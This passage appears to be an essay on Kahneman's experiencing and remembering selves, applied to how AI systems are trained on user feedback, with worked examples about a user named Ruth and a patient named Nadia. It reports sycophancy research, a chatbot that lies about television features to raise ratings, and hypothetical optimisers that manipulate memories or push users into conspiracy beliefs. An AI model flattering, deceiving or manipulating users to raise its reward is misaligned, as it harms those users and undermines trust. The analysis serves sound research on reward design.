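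Weighting the two would seem to solve the problem. Suppose that a woman is choosing between two jobs. In the first, her average mood would be 6 out of 10 and her satisfaction 8. In the second, they would be 8 and 5. If w is the weight on mood and 1 − w the weight on satisfaction, the first job is better when

6w + 8(1 − w) > 8w + 5(1 − w),

which holds when w is below 0.6. So the choice of weight decides the question, and neither her mood nor her satisfaction tells her what the weight should be.

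The weight also has no fixed meaning, because the two scales have no common unit. If the survey measured satisfaction out of 20 instead of 10, the two jobs would score 16 and 10, and the first job would be better whenever w was below 0.75. With a weight of 0.7 on mood, she should take the second job on the ten-point scale and the first on the twenty-point scale. Before choosing a weight, someone would have to decide how much satisfaction is worth a given amount of good mood, which is the same question as before.

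In the interview with Harris, Kahneman considers advising people to make experienced happiness their main goal and to be satisfied with their lives to the extent that they achieve it. The evaluations would then agree, and no weights would be needed. But this would work only if people gave up their other goals and values, and he does not expect many to want that.

The alternative, which Kahneman attributes to his 1997 paper with Wakker and Sarin, starts from people's rankings of whole lives and adjusts the value of moments to fit. Suppose a woman rates each hour of a two-hour concert 5 and each hour of a two-hour film 6, but judges the concert the better evening because music matters more to her. Raising the concert's rating from 5 to 7 would give it a total of 14 against the film's 12. The totals would then agree with her ranking, but only because we used her ranking to adjust them. As Kahneman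 says, we would no longer be accepting her report of how happy she was at the time.

In the 2022 conversation he says he had always thought social policy should aim to reduce misery more than to increase happiness. That priority could settle some conflicts. If severe suffering comes first, a government should relieve people in constant pain before it helps those who are comfortable but disappointed with their careers. But the rule does not help when nobody is suffering severely, as in the choice between the two jobs.

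The Texas data contain a milder conflict of this kind. Divorced women reported slightly lower life satisfaction than married women but slightly better moods. These small group differences do not show how divorce affects any particular woman. But if a married woman expected the same changes in her own life, she could conclude from the mixed view only that she would gain in one way and lose in the other. She might reasonably decide without weighting the two numerically. A researcher who had to report whether divorced women were better off would have to choose how much weight to give each measure, and Kahneman's theory does not specify this.

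## What AI systems learn from: moments, ratings and later regret

AI developers also have to choose between measures of how people are doing, though they may not think of it that way. A chatbot or video feed improves by adjusting to a record of people's reactions, called its training signal, and any such record leaves out some reactions.

Suppose a woman called Ruth missed her sister's birthday dinner, the two have quarrelled, and she asks a chatbot whether she should apologise. The developer could learn how well the chatbot did from four kinds of signal:

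1. Reactions during use, such as how long Ruth reads each reply and whether she keeps typing.
2. A rating at the end of a reply or session, such as a thumbs-up or a score out of five.
3. A judgement that the developer asks for days or weeks later, such as whether she is glad she took the advice.
4. Outcomes that the developer measures without asking her, such as whether she and her sister are in touch again.

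Reactions during use come closest to the experiencing self, because they happen during the experience. But sending another message is a choice, and Ruth may keep typing because the replies comfort her or because she is too upset to stop. Kahneman and Riis wanted to ask people whether they would like the present moment to continue. Observing whether they continue does not answer that question.

Recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on social media, news sites and video platforms, illustrate the difference. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) explain in *What are you optimizing for?* that early systems often showed people whatever they were most likely to click on, which rewarded attention-grabbing titles over good content. Companies including Yahoo and Facebook then began to use dwell time, which is how long a person spends on a page before coming back. Stray and colleagues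 warned that replacing clicks with time spent in an app might reduce clickbait but increase addiction.

They also proposed a retrospective signal. A platform could show people a summary of their past month's use, give them time to reflect, and ask how well that use matched their goals. Some technology companies had already used versions of this idea, sometimes calling it "the regret test".

### Later is not the same as remembered

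Critics of such products often contrast short-term satisfaction with long-term benefit. This is easily confused with the contrast between experience and memory, but the two are independent. Suppose the chatbot tells Ruth that she has nothing to apologise for:

| | That evening | Three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| How she feels at the time | Relieved as she reads the reply | Lonely, because her sister has not called |
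| How she judges the conversation looking back | Helpful, five out of five | Bad advice |

When a user rates a conversation five out of five a minute after it ends, she is already rating it from memory. If she feels lonely three weeks later, that loneliness is as much an experience as any relief she felt at the time. Someone who cared only about felt moments would count both, so a defender of the experiencing self has as much reason as anyone to want long-term data.

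Ruth's judgement after three weeks is a less reliable record of the conversation than her rating that evening. She may have forgotten most of it, and if the peak-end rule holds, one striking sentence may dominate what she remembers. But she now knows that her sister has not called. Knowing the outcome may also mislead her, because good advice can turn out badly. If the chatbot had told her to apologise and her sister had refused to listen, she might have blamed the chatbot.

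A developer who mainly wants the new information could ask Ruth whether the two of them have spoken, rather than whether the advice was good. She would still be answering from memory, but she is unlikely to misremember whether they spoke.

### How ratings shape a chatbot's replies

Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, rely heavily on ratings of single replies. Once a model has learned to predict text, they refine it by a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In outline:

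1. The model writes two replies to the same message.
2. A rater says which is better.
3. The developer trains a second model to predict these choices by giving every reply a score.
4. The developer adjusts the first model so that it produces high-scoring replies more often.

A common formula links the scores in step 3 to the raters' choices:

probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

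A modest majority among raters can become a strong tendency in the model. If 60% of raters prefer a reassuring reply to a critical one, the two scores end up about 0.4 apart. Suppose that these are the only two possible replies and that they start out equally likely. In theory, the training in step 4 makes the odds of the reassuring reply e^(0.4 ÷ β) to 1, where β measures how strongly the developer holds the model to its original behaviour. If β is 0.1, the odds are more than 50 to 1. Real training is messier and may stop well short of these odds.

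A rating of this kind judges an episode after it ends, so it belongs to the remembering self, but the episode is very short and the rating comes almost immediately. The rater may also be someone other than the user. A person who compares two answers to Ruth's question has not quarrelled with Ruth's sister and will not live with the result. Their judgement is more like a choice between written descriptions of the cold-water trials, and it belongs to neither of Ruth's selves.

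In *Position* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues argue that this signal works well for tasks whose success is immediately obvious, such as writing code that runs. They think it fails when people ask for help with relationships or hard decisions, because what a person wants to hear may differ from what would serve them. They add that commercial goals such as retention contribute to the problem. They propose that companies offer at least one optional mode trained and evaluated for long-term well-being.

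As an example of the problem, Anderson and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 withdrawal of an overly flattering update to GPT-4o. They suggest that it was more than a rare accident, since raters who reward agreement will tend to produce an agreeable model. The case fits that explanation but is weak evidence for it, because an update can change several things at once. They also note that users complained again when the assistant became cold, so this feedback pushed in both directions.

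Expert raters may not solve the problem either. In *When AI Gives Advice*, a 2026 study by some of the same researchers, experts compared advice from language models with the most popular advice on Reddit. They ranked the models higher overall and on effectiveness and warmth. They also preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users too much. Experts may judge advice well, but these experts also rated it without seeing what happened to anyone who followed it.

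### Agreeable replies and their effects

Anderson and colleagues rely heavily on *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), a study in *Science* by Cheng, Lee and colleagues. The researchers first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do, and found that the models did so 49% more often than people did. For 2,000 of the test cases, they used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, and the models still sided with the writer in 51% of them.

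They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. Half of them talked to a version that endorsed their actions and half to a version that did not. Afterwards, they answered questions on scales from 1 to 7. The table gives the difference that the sycophantic version made:

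| | Difference in average score | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.04 | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 | −10% |
| Rating of the replies' quality | +0.46 | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again | +0.61 | +13% |

The effects on judgement were larger in the other two experiments, in which people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply. In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but its agreement with them influenced them just as much.

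The quality rating is the important result for training, because preference-based training uses this kind of signal. People gave higher ratings to the replies that left them less willing to apologise, so a developer who trained on those ratings would presumably get a more sycophantic model. Cheng and colleagues did not train a model to test this, but they think it has probably already happened.

The results do not establish that the participants were worse off. The imagined conflicts were cases where the Reddit community had blamed the person asking, but in the live chats the participant was the only source for what had happened, and some may have had good reason not to apologise. According to the study's 2025 preprint, the researchers chose ambiguous and fairly minor conflicts, partly to leave room for people to change their minds. They compared a chatbot that approved with one that disapproved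 and had no neutral version, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues also measured people's intentions straight after the chat, so it would take a later follow-up to find out whether they came to depend on the chatbot or regretted not apologising.

Even so, the study reveals a problem that the distinction between the two selves does not capture. The participants probably enjoyed being told they were right, and they rated the conversation highly afterwards. Their experience and memory of the chat would then agree, and both would favour the flattering version. Any harm would come later, and some of it would fall on the other person in the conflict, whose view the ratings do not include.

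### Advice that people followed

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, did check back with people later. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They recruited 2,302 people, a representative sample of the UK population, for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the chatbot had different instructions for each group. A ninth, the control group, talked about hobbies. About 95% of participants answered further questions two to three weeks later.

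By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. So did 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies, since the chatbot had given them suggestions too. Even among people who had described their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice.

The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower (by 0.09) than people who had discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the gap was 0.02, and its margin of error (−0.07 to 0.04) included zero. Giving the chatbot personal information about participants made them follow its advice slightly more often (77.7% against 73.6%). It also slightly improved their well-being at the follow-up, but their well-being was still no better than the hobby group's.

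Anderson and colleagues summarise this by saying that people readily take AI advice but their well-being doesn't improve. That is accurate only in comparison with talking about hobbies, because everyone in the study had a conversation. Both kinds may have helped a little, or neither may have. The researchers also replaced potentially harmful replies before participants saw them, and each person had only one conversation, so the results don't tell us much about months of use.

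The study is a good test of the training signals because it collected several of them. A developer who used the well-being score at the end of the session would conclude that the chatbot should talk about hobbies. Training on that score would reward replies that steered Ruth away from her quarrel, although three weeks later neither topic had a measurable advantage. This resembles the cold-water trials in one respect, since a measure taken as an episode ends can penalise something whose later effects are no worse.

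The delayed question also had problems. Luettgau and colleagues asked people whether the advice had made them feel better. Those who had followed it answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who had not, and they reported larger gains in well-being. The same was true of the people who had received advice about hobbies. Perhaps acting on almost any suggestion helps, or perhaps people who are ready to make a change both follow advice and feel better. People may also credit advice because they made the effort to follow it. If so, a developer who rewarded a chatbot for later approval might get one that gives easy advice.

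We cannot tell from the well-being score whether experience and memory diverged, because the score combines ratings of current mood with questions about satisfaction. A person who felt worse but judged life to be going better could score the same as before.

### Training with simulated hindsight

A developer can simulate what would happen next instead of waiting weeks to find out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advise shoppers. Each simulated shopper needed a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television. Only the chatbot could see which of three products had it, so the shopper had to rely on the chatbot.

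Liang and colleagues argue that a rating given straight after such a conversation is partly a prediction:

immediate rating ≈ how good the shopper expects the outcome to be, given what the chatbot said

hindsight rating ≈ how good the outcome is, according to a simulation that leaves out what the chatbot said

A chatbot can raise the first by making the shopper too optimistic. It can't raise the second that way, because its claims don't affect whether the television has 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulation is inaccurate, since its errors don't depend on the chatbot's replies. An inaccurate simulation could still teach the chatbot to give bad advice, but it wouldn't reward the chatbot for misleading anyone.

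Researchers trained one version of a shopping chatbot on immediate ratings and another on hindsight ratings. Both kinds of rating came from a larger language model simulating the shopper, so no people took part in the main training. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the value of what shoppers bought fell. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

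Liang and colleagues then tested the two versions on 200 people, who received a shopping requirement, questioned a chatbot and decided whether to buy. The participants rated the chatbot, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the chatbot again. Buyers could then keep the item or return it. The researchers also scored each decision as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable item, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable item divided by the price paid. Someone who paid $500 for a suitable item when the cheapest one cost $400 would score 0.8.

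| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots have nearly equal scores in the first row, so a developer who looked only at immediate ratings would have thought them equally good. Their scores differ a great deal in the other rows, which is strong evidence that immediate ratings can mislead, at least when a chatbot knows something the user needs and cannot check.

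The participants gave their second rating in the same session as the first, so their memories had almost no time to fade and their feelings almost no time to change. Between the two ratings, they had learned one new fact. The result therefore supports informed judgements over uninformed ones, but it doesn't show whether people judge better after a delay.

Shopping also suits the method unusually well because a buyer finds out whether a television has 8K resolution. If Ruth decides not to apologise to her sister, she will never learn what would have happened if she had. A chatbot that convinced her she was in the right may also have shaped how she interprets her sister's silence, so she may still call the advice excellent three weeks later. Hindsight corrects a judgement only if the consequences reach the person and she can recognise them. To simulate hindsight for Ruth, a model would have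 to predict how her sister would respond to an apology, which is much harder than looking up a product feature.

### Learning from delayed outcomes

Delayed feedback is also hard to use. Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking a chatbot for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. Each time, it replies that the other person is probably just busy. No single reply is clearly bad, but weeks of them may delay an honest look at the situation. If the user later says, "I wish I'd seen it sooner," the developer has one comment on perhaps a hundred replies and no obvious way to tell how much each one contributed. Machine-learning researchers call this the credit-assignment problem.

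Anderson and colleagues suggest three solutions, each requiring more resources than the last. The first is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as whether it helps the user tolerate uncertainty or consider someone else's view. A developer would first have to check that these features predict better outcomes. The second is to train a model that predicts from an unfinished conversation how things will turn out, and to use its predictions as a signal during the conversation. The third is to compare whole conversations and prefer those that end in less regret or greater clarity. This mostly avoids the problem of working out how much each reply contributed to the outcome, but someone has to collect users' later judgments.

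Another obstacle is that well-being changes slowly while developers optimise AI systems in fast cycles, as Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024) point out in *Positive AI*. A developer may replace one version of a system before learning how its users are doing.

Some critics object that follow-up questions are too unreliable to train on and would encourage companies to collect intrusive data. Anderson and colleagues accept that measurement is difficult, and recommend brief follow-ups for people who opt in, initially for evaluation only. They reply that the usual alternatives, such as engagement and retention, also affect people's lives, and that nobody checks those effects. This is a fair reply, but opting in creates a bias, because people who regret relying on a chatbot may have stopped using it. Measuring outcomes without asking users would avoid that bias, but the developer would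 then have to collect the kind of intrusive data the critics object to, such as whether Ruth had called her sister.

### An agent that attends to peaks and endings

Developers can also use findings about memory without training a model on anyone's memories. In *Alignment in Time* (2026), Shi and DiFranzo describe a method for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Their program looks for signs that the work is going badly, such as repetition or drifting off topic, and treats them as a rough measure of the user's frustration. It then shifts computing effort from less important steps to the bad moments and the ending, without changing the underlying model.

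They justify this by the peak-end rule, and define the quality of a task's course as

quality = (weight × best step) + (weight × average of the last two steps)

This formula does not quite match their stated aim of repairing the worst moments. Suppose eight steps score 6, 6, 2, 6, 6, 6, 6 and 6, and each weight is one half. The quality is 6. If the program repairs the third step, raising its score to 6, the quality is still 6, because the best step and the last two have not changed. The repair can count only through a separate penalty for frustration.

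Shi and DiFranzo tested the method on small language models, mostly with eight-step tasks. Average quality was about 14% higher than with a simpler method that also favoured peaks and endings, and the cost was about 6% higher. No people took part. The researchers used the models' behaviour to calculate quality, frustration and the probability that a user would return, so the results cannot show whether anyone would remember the work more favourably.

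When the last step of a task produces the finished report or program, extra effort there is useful whether or not it improves anyone's memory of the task. But in a conversation like Ruth's, the ending may be no more important than the middle. A warm final message could make her remember poor advice more fondly and give her less reason to question it.

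## What an AI that optimises well-being should weight

Even a developer with a perfect record of what people felt and what they later thought would have to decide which of the two a system should try to improve. Suppose an AI assistant is booking a painful treatment for a woman called Nadia, and her clinic offers two versions that work equally well. The short one takes fifteen minutes, and if she rated her discomfort for each five minutes, she would give 2, 5 and 8. The long one starts the same way, but the nurse leaves the needle still for another five minutes before taking it out, and Nadia would rate those minutes 4. Varey and Kahneman's subjects judged these two series of ratings and thought the longer one less bad.

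The assistant could minimise total felt discomfort, remembered discomfort, or a mix of the two. The table uses the peak-end formula for remembered discomfort and adds a third version in which the last five minutes are painless. A rating-minute is one minute at a discomfort rating of 1.

| Version | Sum of the ratings | Sum in rating-minutes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-5-8 | 15 | 75 | 8 |
| 2-5-8-4 | 19 | 95 | 6 |
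| 2-5-8-0 | 15 | 75 | 4 |

An assistant should first check whether the clinic can offer Nadia a painless ending like the one in the smear-test trial, which would take only five minutes of her time. If it can't, the short version would give her less pain in total, but she would remember the long one as less unpleasant.

### What a weight means

With a weight of w on the sum and 1 − w on the verdict, the short version scores 15w + 8(1 − w) and the long one 19w + 6(1 − w). A lower score is better, so the assistant should book the long version when

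4w < 2(1 − w),

which holds when w is below 1/3.

If the developer counts the sum in minutes, the long version adds 20 rating-minutes instead of 4 units, because each rating lasts five minutes. The long version then wins only when 20w < 2(1 − w), or when w is below 1/11. If the developer counts in seconds, w has to be below 1/601. As with mood and satisfaction, the answer depends on the units. A weight of 0.2 sends Nadia to the long version if the developer simply adds up the ratings, and to the short version if the developer counts in minutes.

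The different thresholds express the same rate of exchange. The long version adds 20 rating-minutes of discomfort and makes the memory 2 points milder, so it is worth booking if Nadia would accept more than 10 rating-minutes of discomfort to make a memory one point milder. If a developer states this rate with its units, Nadia can agree or disagree with it, which she can't do with a bare weight of 0.2.

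Even a fixed rate gives odd results when episodes differ a lot in length. The sum grows with every minute, but the verdict stays on a ten-point scale. At 10 rating-minutes per point, the greatest possible improvement in a memory, from 10 to 0, counts only as much as ten minutes at the worst discomfort. In a treatment that lasts for weeks, the memory would hardly affect the assistant's choice, even if Nadia were going to think about it for the rest of her life.

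A developer could multiply the verdict by the length of the episode, so that the verdict and the sum are both in rating-minutes. But Nadia's verdict leaves out length, so the multiplied number would no longer represent her opinion of the treatment. The two versions would also tie on it, at 8 × 15 = 120 and 6 × 20 = 120, so any weight on the sum would favour the short one.

### What a capable system would do with each objective

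A rough objective may do little harm while the assistant only chooses between two versions of a treatment. A more capable system could search for options the developer never considered, and some of these will score well for bad reasons.

A system that optimises only Nadia's verdict can improve its score by adding mild pain at the end. Extending 2-5-8 to 2-5-8-1 adds five minutes of slight discomfort, which raises the sum from 15 to 16 but lowers the verdict from 8 to 4.5. That trade may be good for Nadia too. The series 2-5-8-8-8-1 is a bad trade for her because its sum is 32, but its verdict is also 4.5, so the system has no reason to spare her the extra ten minutes at the worst level. Real memories are more complex than the peak-end formula, but duration affects them so little that the incentive would probably remain.

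The system could also influence Nadia's memory directly. It could ask the clinic for a drug that prevents her from remembering, as in Dennett's example of surgery with curare, or send her a cheerful message that evening about how quickly it had all gone. Either would improve her verdict without changing anything she felt during the procedure.

A system that maximises the sum of moments would book the short version, and few people would object. Its failures are easier to see over a lifetime. Stray and colleagues mention evidence that many people watch more television than they later endorse. Suppose Nadia spends her evenings painting, which she enjoys at 5 out of 10, but would enjoy television at 7. She says she wants to paint. The system can raise the sum only by overriding her or getting her to want something else. If talking her out of painting makes her miserable for a while and lowers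 the sum by 100 points, fifty hours of television make up the loss.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this kind of incentive in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their main example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. Leaving him alone scores 0. A system that adds up the ratings Bob gives at the time will convert him if it has three rounds, because −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that uses his final opinion of every round will convert him even if there is only one, because he is already a believer when he gives the score.

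They also prove that the first incentive is not limited to Bob's case. In a simple class of cases, if changing a person raises their long-run average rating, a system that adds up ratings will change them, provided that it plans far enough ahead, because the loss from making the change is limited and the gain recurs. Making the system short-sighted does not reliably help, because some harmful influence raises ratings immediately. For instance, a system that looks only one step ahead favours clickbait more than one that counts the user's later loss of trust.

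Mixing the two measures limits both kinds of failure but removes neither. With w at one half and the sum counted per rating, the short version scores 11.5, the long one 12.5 and 2-5-8-1 scores 10.25, where lower is better. The system would no longer add five minutes at 4, but it would still add five minutes at 1. Erasing the memory altogether would cut the short version's score by 4 points, so the system would accept up to eight more units of felt pain to do it, over half the original 15.

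### Russell's uncertain machine

One response is to stop the machine from treating any such score as final. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a machine should aim only to realise people's preferences, start out uncertain what these are, and learn about them from what people do. Such a machine would treat the sum and the verdict as evidence about what Nadia wants.

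Russell notes that Kahneman seemed to be of two minds about the cold-water experiment, since he called the students' choice a mistake but also wrote that "A theory of well-being that ignores what people want cannot be sustained." Russell leans towards the second view. If a woman has tried Pepsi and Coke and strongly prefers Pepsi, he says, it would be absurd to make her drink Coke because secret readings of her pleasure added up to more for Coke. He adds that no law requires people to prefer the larger sum. Someone could prefer five moments worth 0, 0, 40, 0 and 0 to five moments worth 10 each, although the second series adds up to more. Adding up rewards began as a convenience in mathematical models, and the later justifications rest on assumptions that real preferences need not satisfy.

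Russell also suggests that the remembering self may judge an experience partly by what it will add to later memories, and is presumably the better judge of that. This is a fair point, but for most of the cold-water students the milder memory was probably not worth the extra pain. He does not tell the machine to side with either self. His 2019 slides from the Future of Life Institute only list the two selves under "inconsistent, non-additive, memory-laden preferences", one of several difficulties that human beings present.

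His own account of a preference might not avoid the conflict. He asks the reader to imagine experiencing two future lives as compressed films and then choosing between them. The choice would concern whole lives, including everything the person felt along the way, but the reader would have to compare the films from memory. The students who watched Fredrickson and Kahneman's clips took little account of how long the clips were, so the test might build duration neglect into the preferences it is supposed to reveal.

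Nadia benefits from a machine's uncertainty because it gives the machine a reason to ask her before acting. In an interview on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Russell says that a machine with a fixed objective would never ask permission, since it would assume that its plan was right. A machine that knew its understanding was incomplete would check first.

An invented example shows how much asking helps. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that Nadia would accept at most 2 rating-minutes of discomfort to make her memory one point milder, and a 30% chance that she would accept up to 30. The long version adds 20 rating-minutes of discomfort and makes the memory 2 points milder. It would leave her 16 rating-minutes worse off in the first case (20 − 4) and 40 better off in the second (60 − 20). The table gives the average gain, in rating-minutes, compared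 with always booking the short version.

| What the assistant does | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Books the long version without asking | 0.8 |
| Asks Nadia, whose answer is always right | 12 |
| Asks Nadia, whose answer is wrong one time in four | 6.2 |
| Asks Nadia, who would answer "long" whatever she valued | 0.8 |

Without asking, the assistant would book the long version because the gain in the less likely case is so large, and it would be wrong seven times out of ten. Asking is worth a lot even if Nadia's answers are unreliable, but it is worth nothing in the last row, where her answer does not depend on what she cares about. People who answer from memory and ignore duration are somewhere between the last two rows. Their mistakes are all in the same direction, so asking them again would not correct them.

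The assistant has to know which answers to trust. Russell thinks that a machine can learn from choices so easy that anyone would get them right. If a person takes a $1,000 bill rather than a lump of coal, we can safely conclude that they preferred the money. Nadia's question becomes easy when she sees the two series side by side, with their lengths, and nearly everyone who sees them that way picks the shorter. An assistant that followed Russell's advice would therefore give more weight to this choice than to her unaided memory. I think that is right when one episode contains the other, because a reader can see the extra pain without imagining how the needle feels. It would be less convincing if the choice were between a short, severe treatment and a long, mild one.

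### A mode that the user chooses

Anderson and colleagues leave more of the decision to the user. Their optional well-being mode would let her choose between a concierge that does what she asks, a collaborator that thinks the problem through with her, and a coach that challenges her when it matters. If Nadia asks for the short version, the concierge books it, while the collaborator sets out both versions. The coach might remind her that she cancelled last year's appointment because she remembered the previous one as so unpleasant, and ask whether a gentler ending would help her turn up.

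Several safeguards are meant to keep the coach from becoming a nanny:

- The user picks the role, and she can change it or her goal at any time.
- When the assistant disagrees, it briefly explains why, in terms of goals she has stated or the evidence.
- She can overrule it.
- The company discloses what each mode aims for, such as engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes.
- The company repeats its tests after major updates, to find out whether the model has become more flattering or more discouraging.

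These would have stopped the worst behaviour of the verdict-maximising system. If a company disclosed that its assistant aimed for good memories, it would have to explain to patients why the assistant favoured longer treatments.

However, the mode does not determine how much the memory should count. Anderson and colleagues define well-being as how far an interaction supports a person's functioning and life outcomes over the longer term, and note that a good experience can include pain, as it may for a woman in labour or an athlete setting a personal record. Nadia's two versions have the same medical result, so this definition distinguishes them only if the memory affects what she does later. Some of the measures they suggest favour the remembering self. One is reduced regret. By the peak-end rule, Nadia will probably regret the long version less, so a coach trained to reduce regret would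 learn to recommend it. Another is the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a questionnaire on which people judge their own lives.

They also propose that training should represent competing goals openly, with weights that depend on the context and the role the user has chosen. Somebody still has to set those weights, but users and auditors can argue about explicit weights, which makes them better than weights nobody knows about.

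Anderson and colleagues answer several objections, the first being that most people like assistants trained on immediate preferences and would find one with opinions about their long-term good intrusive and stop using it. They reply that the new mode would be added alongside the ordinary assistant, which would not change. This protects people who do not want a coach, but the people most harmed by a flattering assistant may never choose the new mode.

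A second objection is that any target for well-being imposes contested values. They answer with the list of safeguards, which they admit is incomplete because defaults, labels and screen layouts can still steer people. They want companies to audit these too. An audit can establish whether the coach does what the company says it does, but not whether patients should go through more pain to have better memories.

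The third is that companies could leave the training alone and add roles and warnings to the product. Anderson and colleagues reply that a model trained for approval would keep working against those additions. For example, if Nadia is annoyed by the coach's reminder about last year, the model would tend to drop the subject. That seems plausible, but they do not test it.

### Preferences that the assistant itself changes

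A coach that succeeds will change what Nadia wants, and it is then unclear whether her approval before or after the change should count. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that and order a burger. They compare eight objectives for a system whose user may change, and conclude that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system's best policy is often to do nothing.

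Three of the eight objectives correspond roughly to the positions in Nadia's case. The first uses her evaluation at each moment, which gives the sum. The second uses her evaluation at the end, which is close to the retrospective verdict, but its formula still adds up every step as the final Nadia would rate it, whereas a peak-end verdict ignores most steps. The third uses what she wanted at the start, which is probably the short version if she has read a description of both.

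An AI that holds people to what they wanted at the start can do them serious harm, even if this seems respectful. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which a man called Derek longs to be a poet. An assistant pushes him to become one, and when he finds that he hates the life, it keeps encouraging him because the original Derek would have approved. The same approach would also keep someone who had once been talked into a conspiracy theory from ever leaving it.

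They propose allowing only influence that is "unambiguously desirable". A system may act only if every version of the person that could come about would rate the result at least as highly as the result of doing nothing. The painless ending passes this test because neither the Nadia on the table nor the Nadia who looks back would object to it, unless she minds the five minutes.

With the painful ending, if the clinic normally gives the short version, the assistant can't switch Nadia to the long one, because the Nadia who judges by what she feels would be worse off. If the clinic normally gives the long version, the assistant can't switch her to the short one, because the Nadia who judges from memory would object. So she gets whichever treatment the clinic started with, though her feelings are the same in both cases. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their test may favour inaction. It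 works well for restraining a powerful system, but it doesn't help anyone choose the default.

They also report an exchange about nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything. Paul and Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if the person is better off afterwards in their own judgement. Pettigrew objects that a manipulative nudge can itself cause the person to approve of it, and suggests that the person should approve both before and after. If an assistant quietly books the long version of the treatment, it probably meets Paul and Sunstein's condition, since Nadia will remember the treatment as less bad than she otherwise would. It fails Pettigrew's condition if she would have refused beforehand.

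Pettigrew's wider theory takes a weighted average over a person's different selves, which brings back the problem of choosing a weight. Carroll and colleagues add that if the person resets the weights at every decision, even reasonable weights can produce inconsistent plans. Suppose that on the evening before her treatment Nadia puts 0.2 on the sum, counted per rating, and chooses the long version. Fifteen minutes into it, she might put 0.6 on the sum, which makes stopping the better choice. She would then abandon the plan just as its benefits were supposed to begin.

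### Where consent settles the choice and where it cannot

Much of this seems needlessly complicated if the assistant can tell Nadia that the short version involves less pain in total, that the long one tends to leave a milder memory, and that both work equally well. She is a competent adult with one treatment ahead of her, so I think the assistant should book the version she chooses. She may choose the long one for a poor reason, but the stakes are small, and it is hard to see what would entitle a booking system to overrule her.

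Her consent makes the booking permissible, but it does not establish that the version she chose is better for her, so the developer still has to decide what the assistant should recommend when she asks for its opinion. A milder form of the 1993 dilemma also arises if she has had both versions before, because she might refuse the long one when she reads a description of it but choose it from memory. An assistant with her old ratings can show them to her before she answers, as the experimenter could with the cold-water students. If she still wants the gentler ending, the assistant has no other facts to give her.

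Nadia may also change her mind during the treatment. She might agree to the long version and then, a minute into the extra time, ask the nurse to stop. Russell discusses the legend of Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens, and told them to ignore his pleas to be released. Ulysses would have died if they had untied him, whereas Nadia would lose only a somewhat better memory. The nurse should therefore take the needle out, and an assistant that had arranged the treatment should never have instructed the nurse otherwise. An advance instruction carries more weight when stopping would be dangerous, but stopping during the last five minutes is not dangerous.

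Some patients cannot consent. If a man with severe dementia will have forgotten the needle by lunchtime, the assistant should book the version with the least pain, because there will be no later memory to weigh. But a seven-year-old who faces years of dental work will remember her treatment, and if she comes to dread the dentist, she may suffer before every visit and avoid the ones she needs. Her parents could reasonably accept a little more discomfort now to prevent that.

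Asking for consent is also impractical when the choices are small and frequent. An assistant that arranges Nadia's whole week decides whether her working day ends with an easy task or a dull one, and whether a weekend away has two good days or a flat third day as well. If it asked about each of these, she would soon switch it off. She could instead give it a general instruction, such as to favour good endings when they take little away from the rest of the experience. But she would be giving the instruction before she knew most of the cases it would cover, and a trade-off that suits an injection may not suit a holiday. The assistant would need to tell her now and then what it had been doing, and let her revise the instruction.

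The hardest case is when the assistant has helped to produce the consent. Its description of the two versions can influence Nadia's answer, just as the dental patient's could depend on whether she saw totals or averages. Over several years, its advice may also affect what she cares about. Russell proposes that machines should learn which ways of changing people's preferences those people find acceptable. He thinks that travel or a period of solitary reflection may qualify, because people can welcome these without knowing in advance how their views will change. A conversation with an assistant that gains from one particular answer does not meet that standard. If a developer scored the assistant on how often patients accepted its suggestions, training would favour whatever wording got them to agree, and Nadia's agreement would be much weaker evidence of what she wanted.
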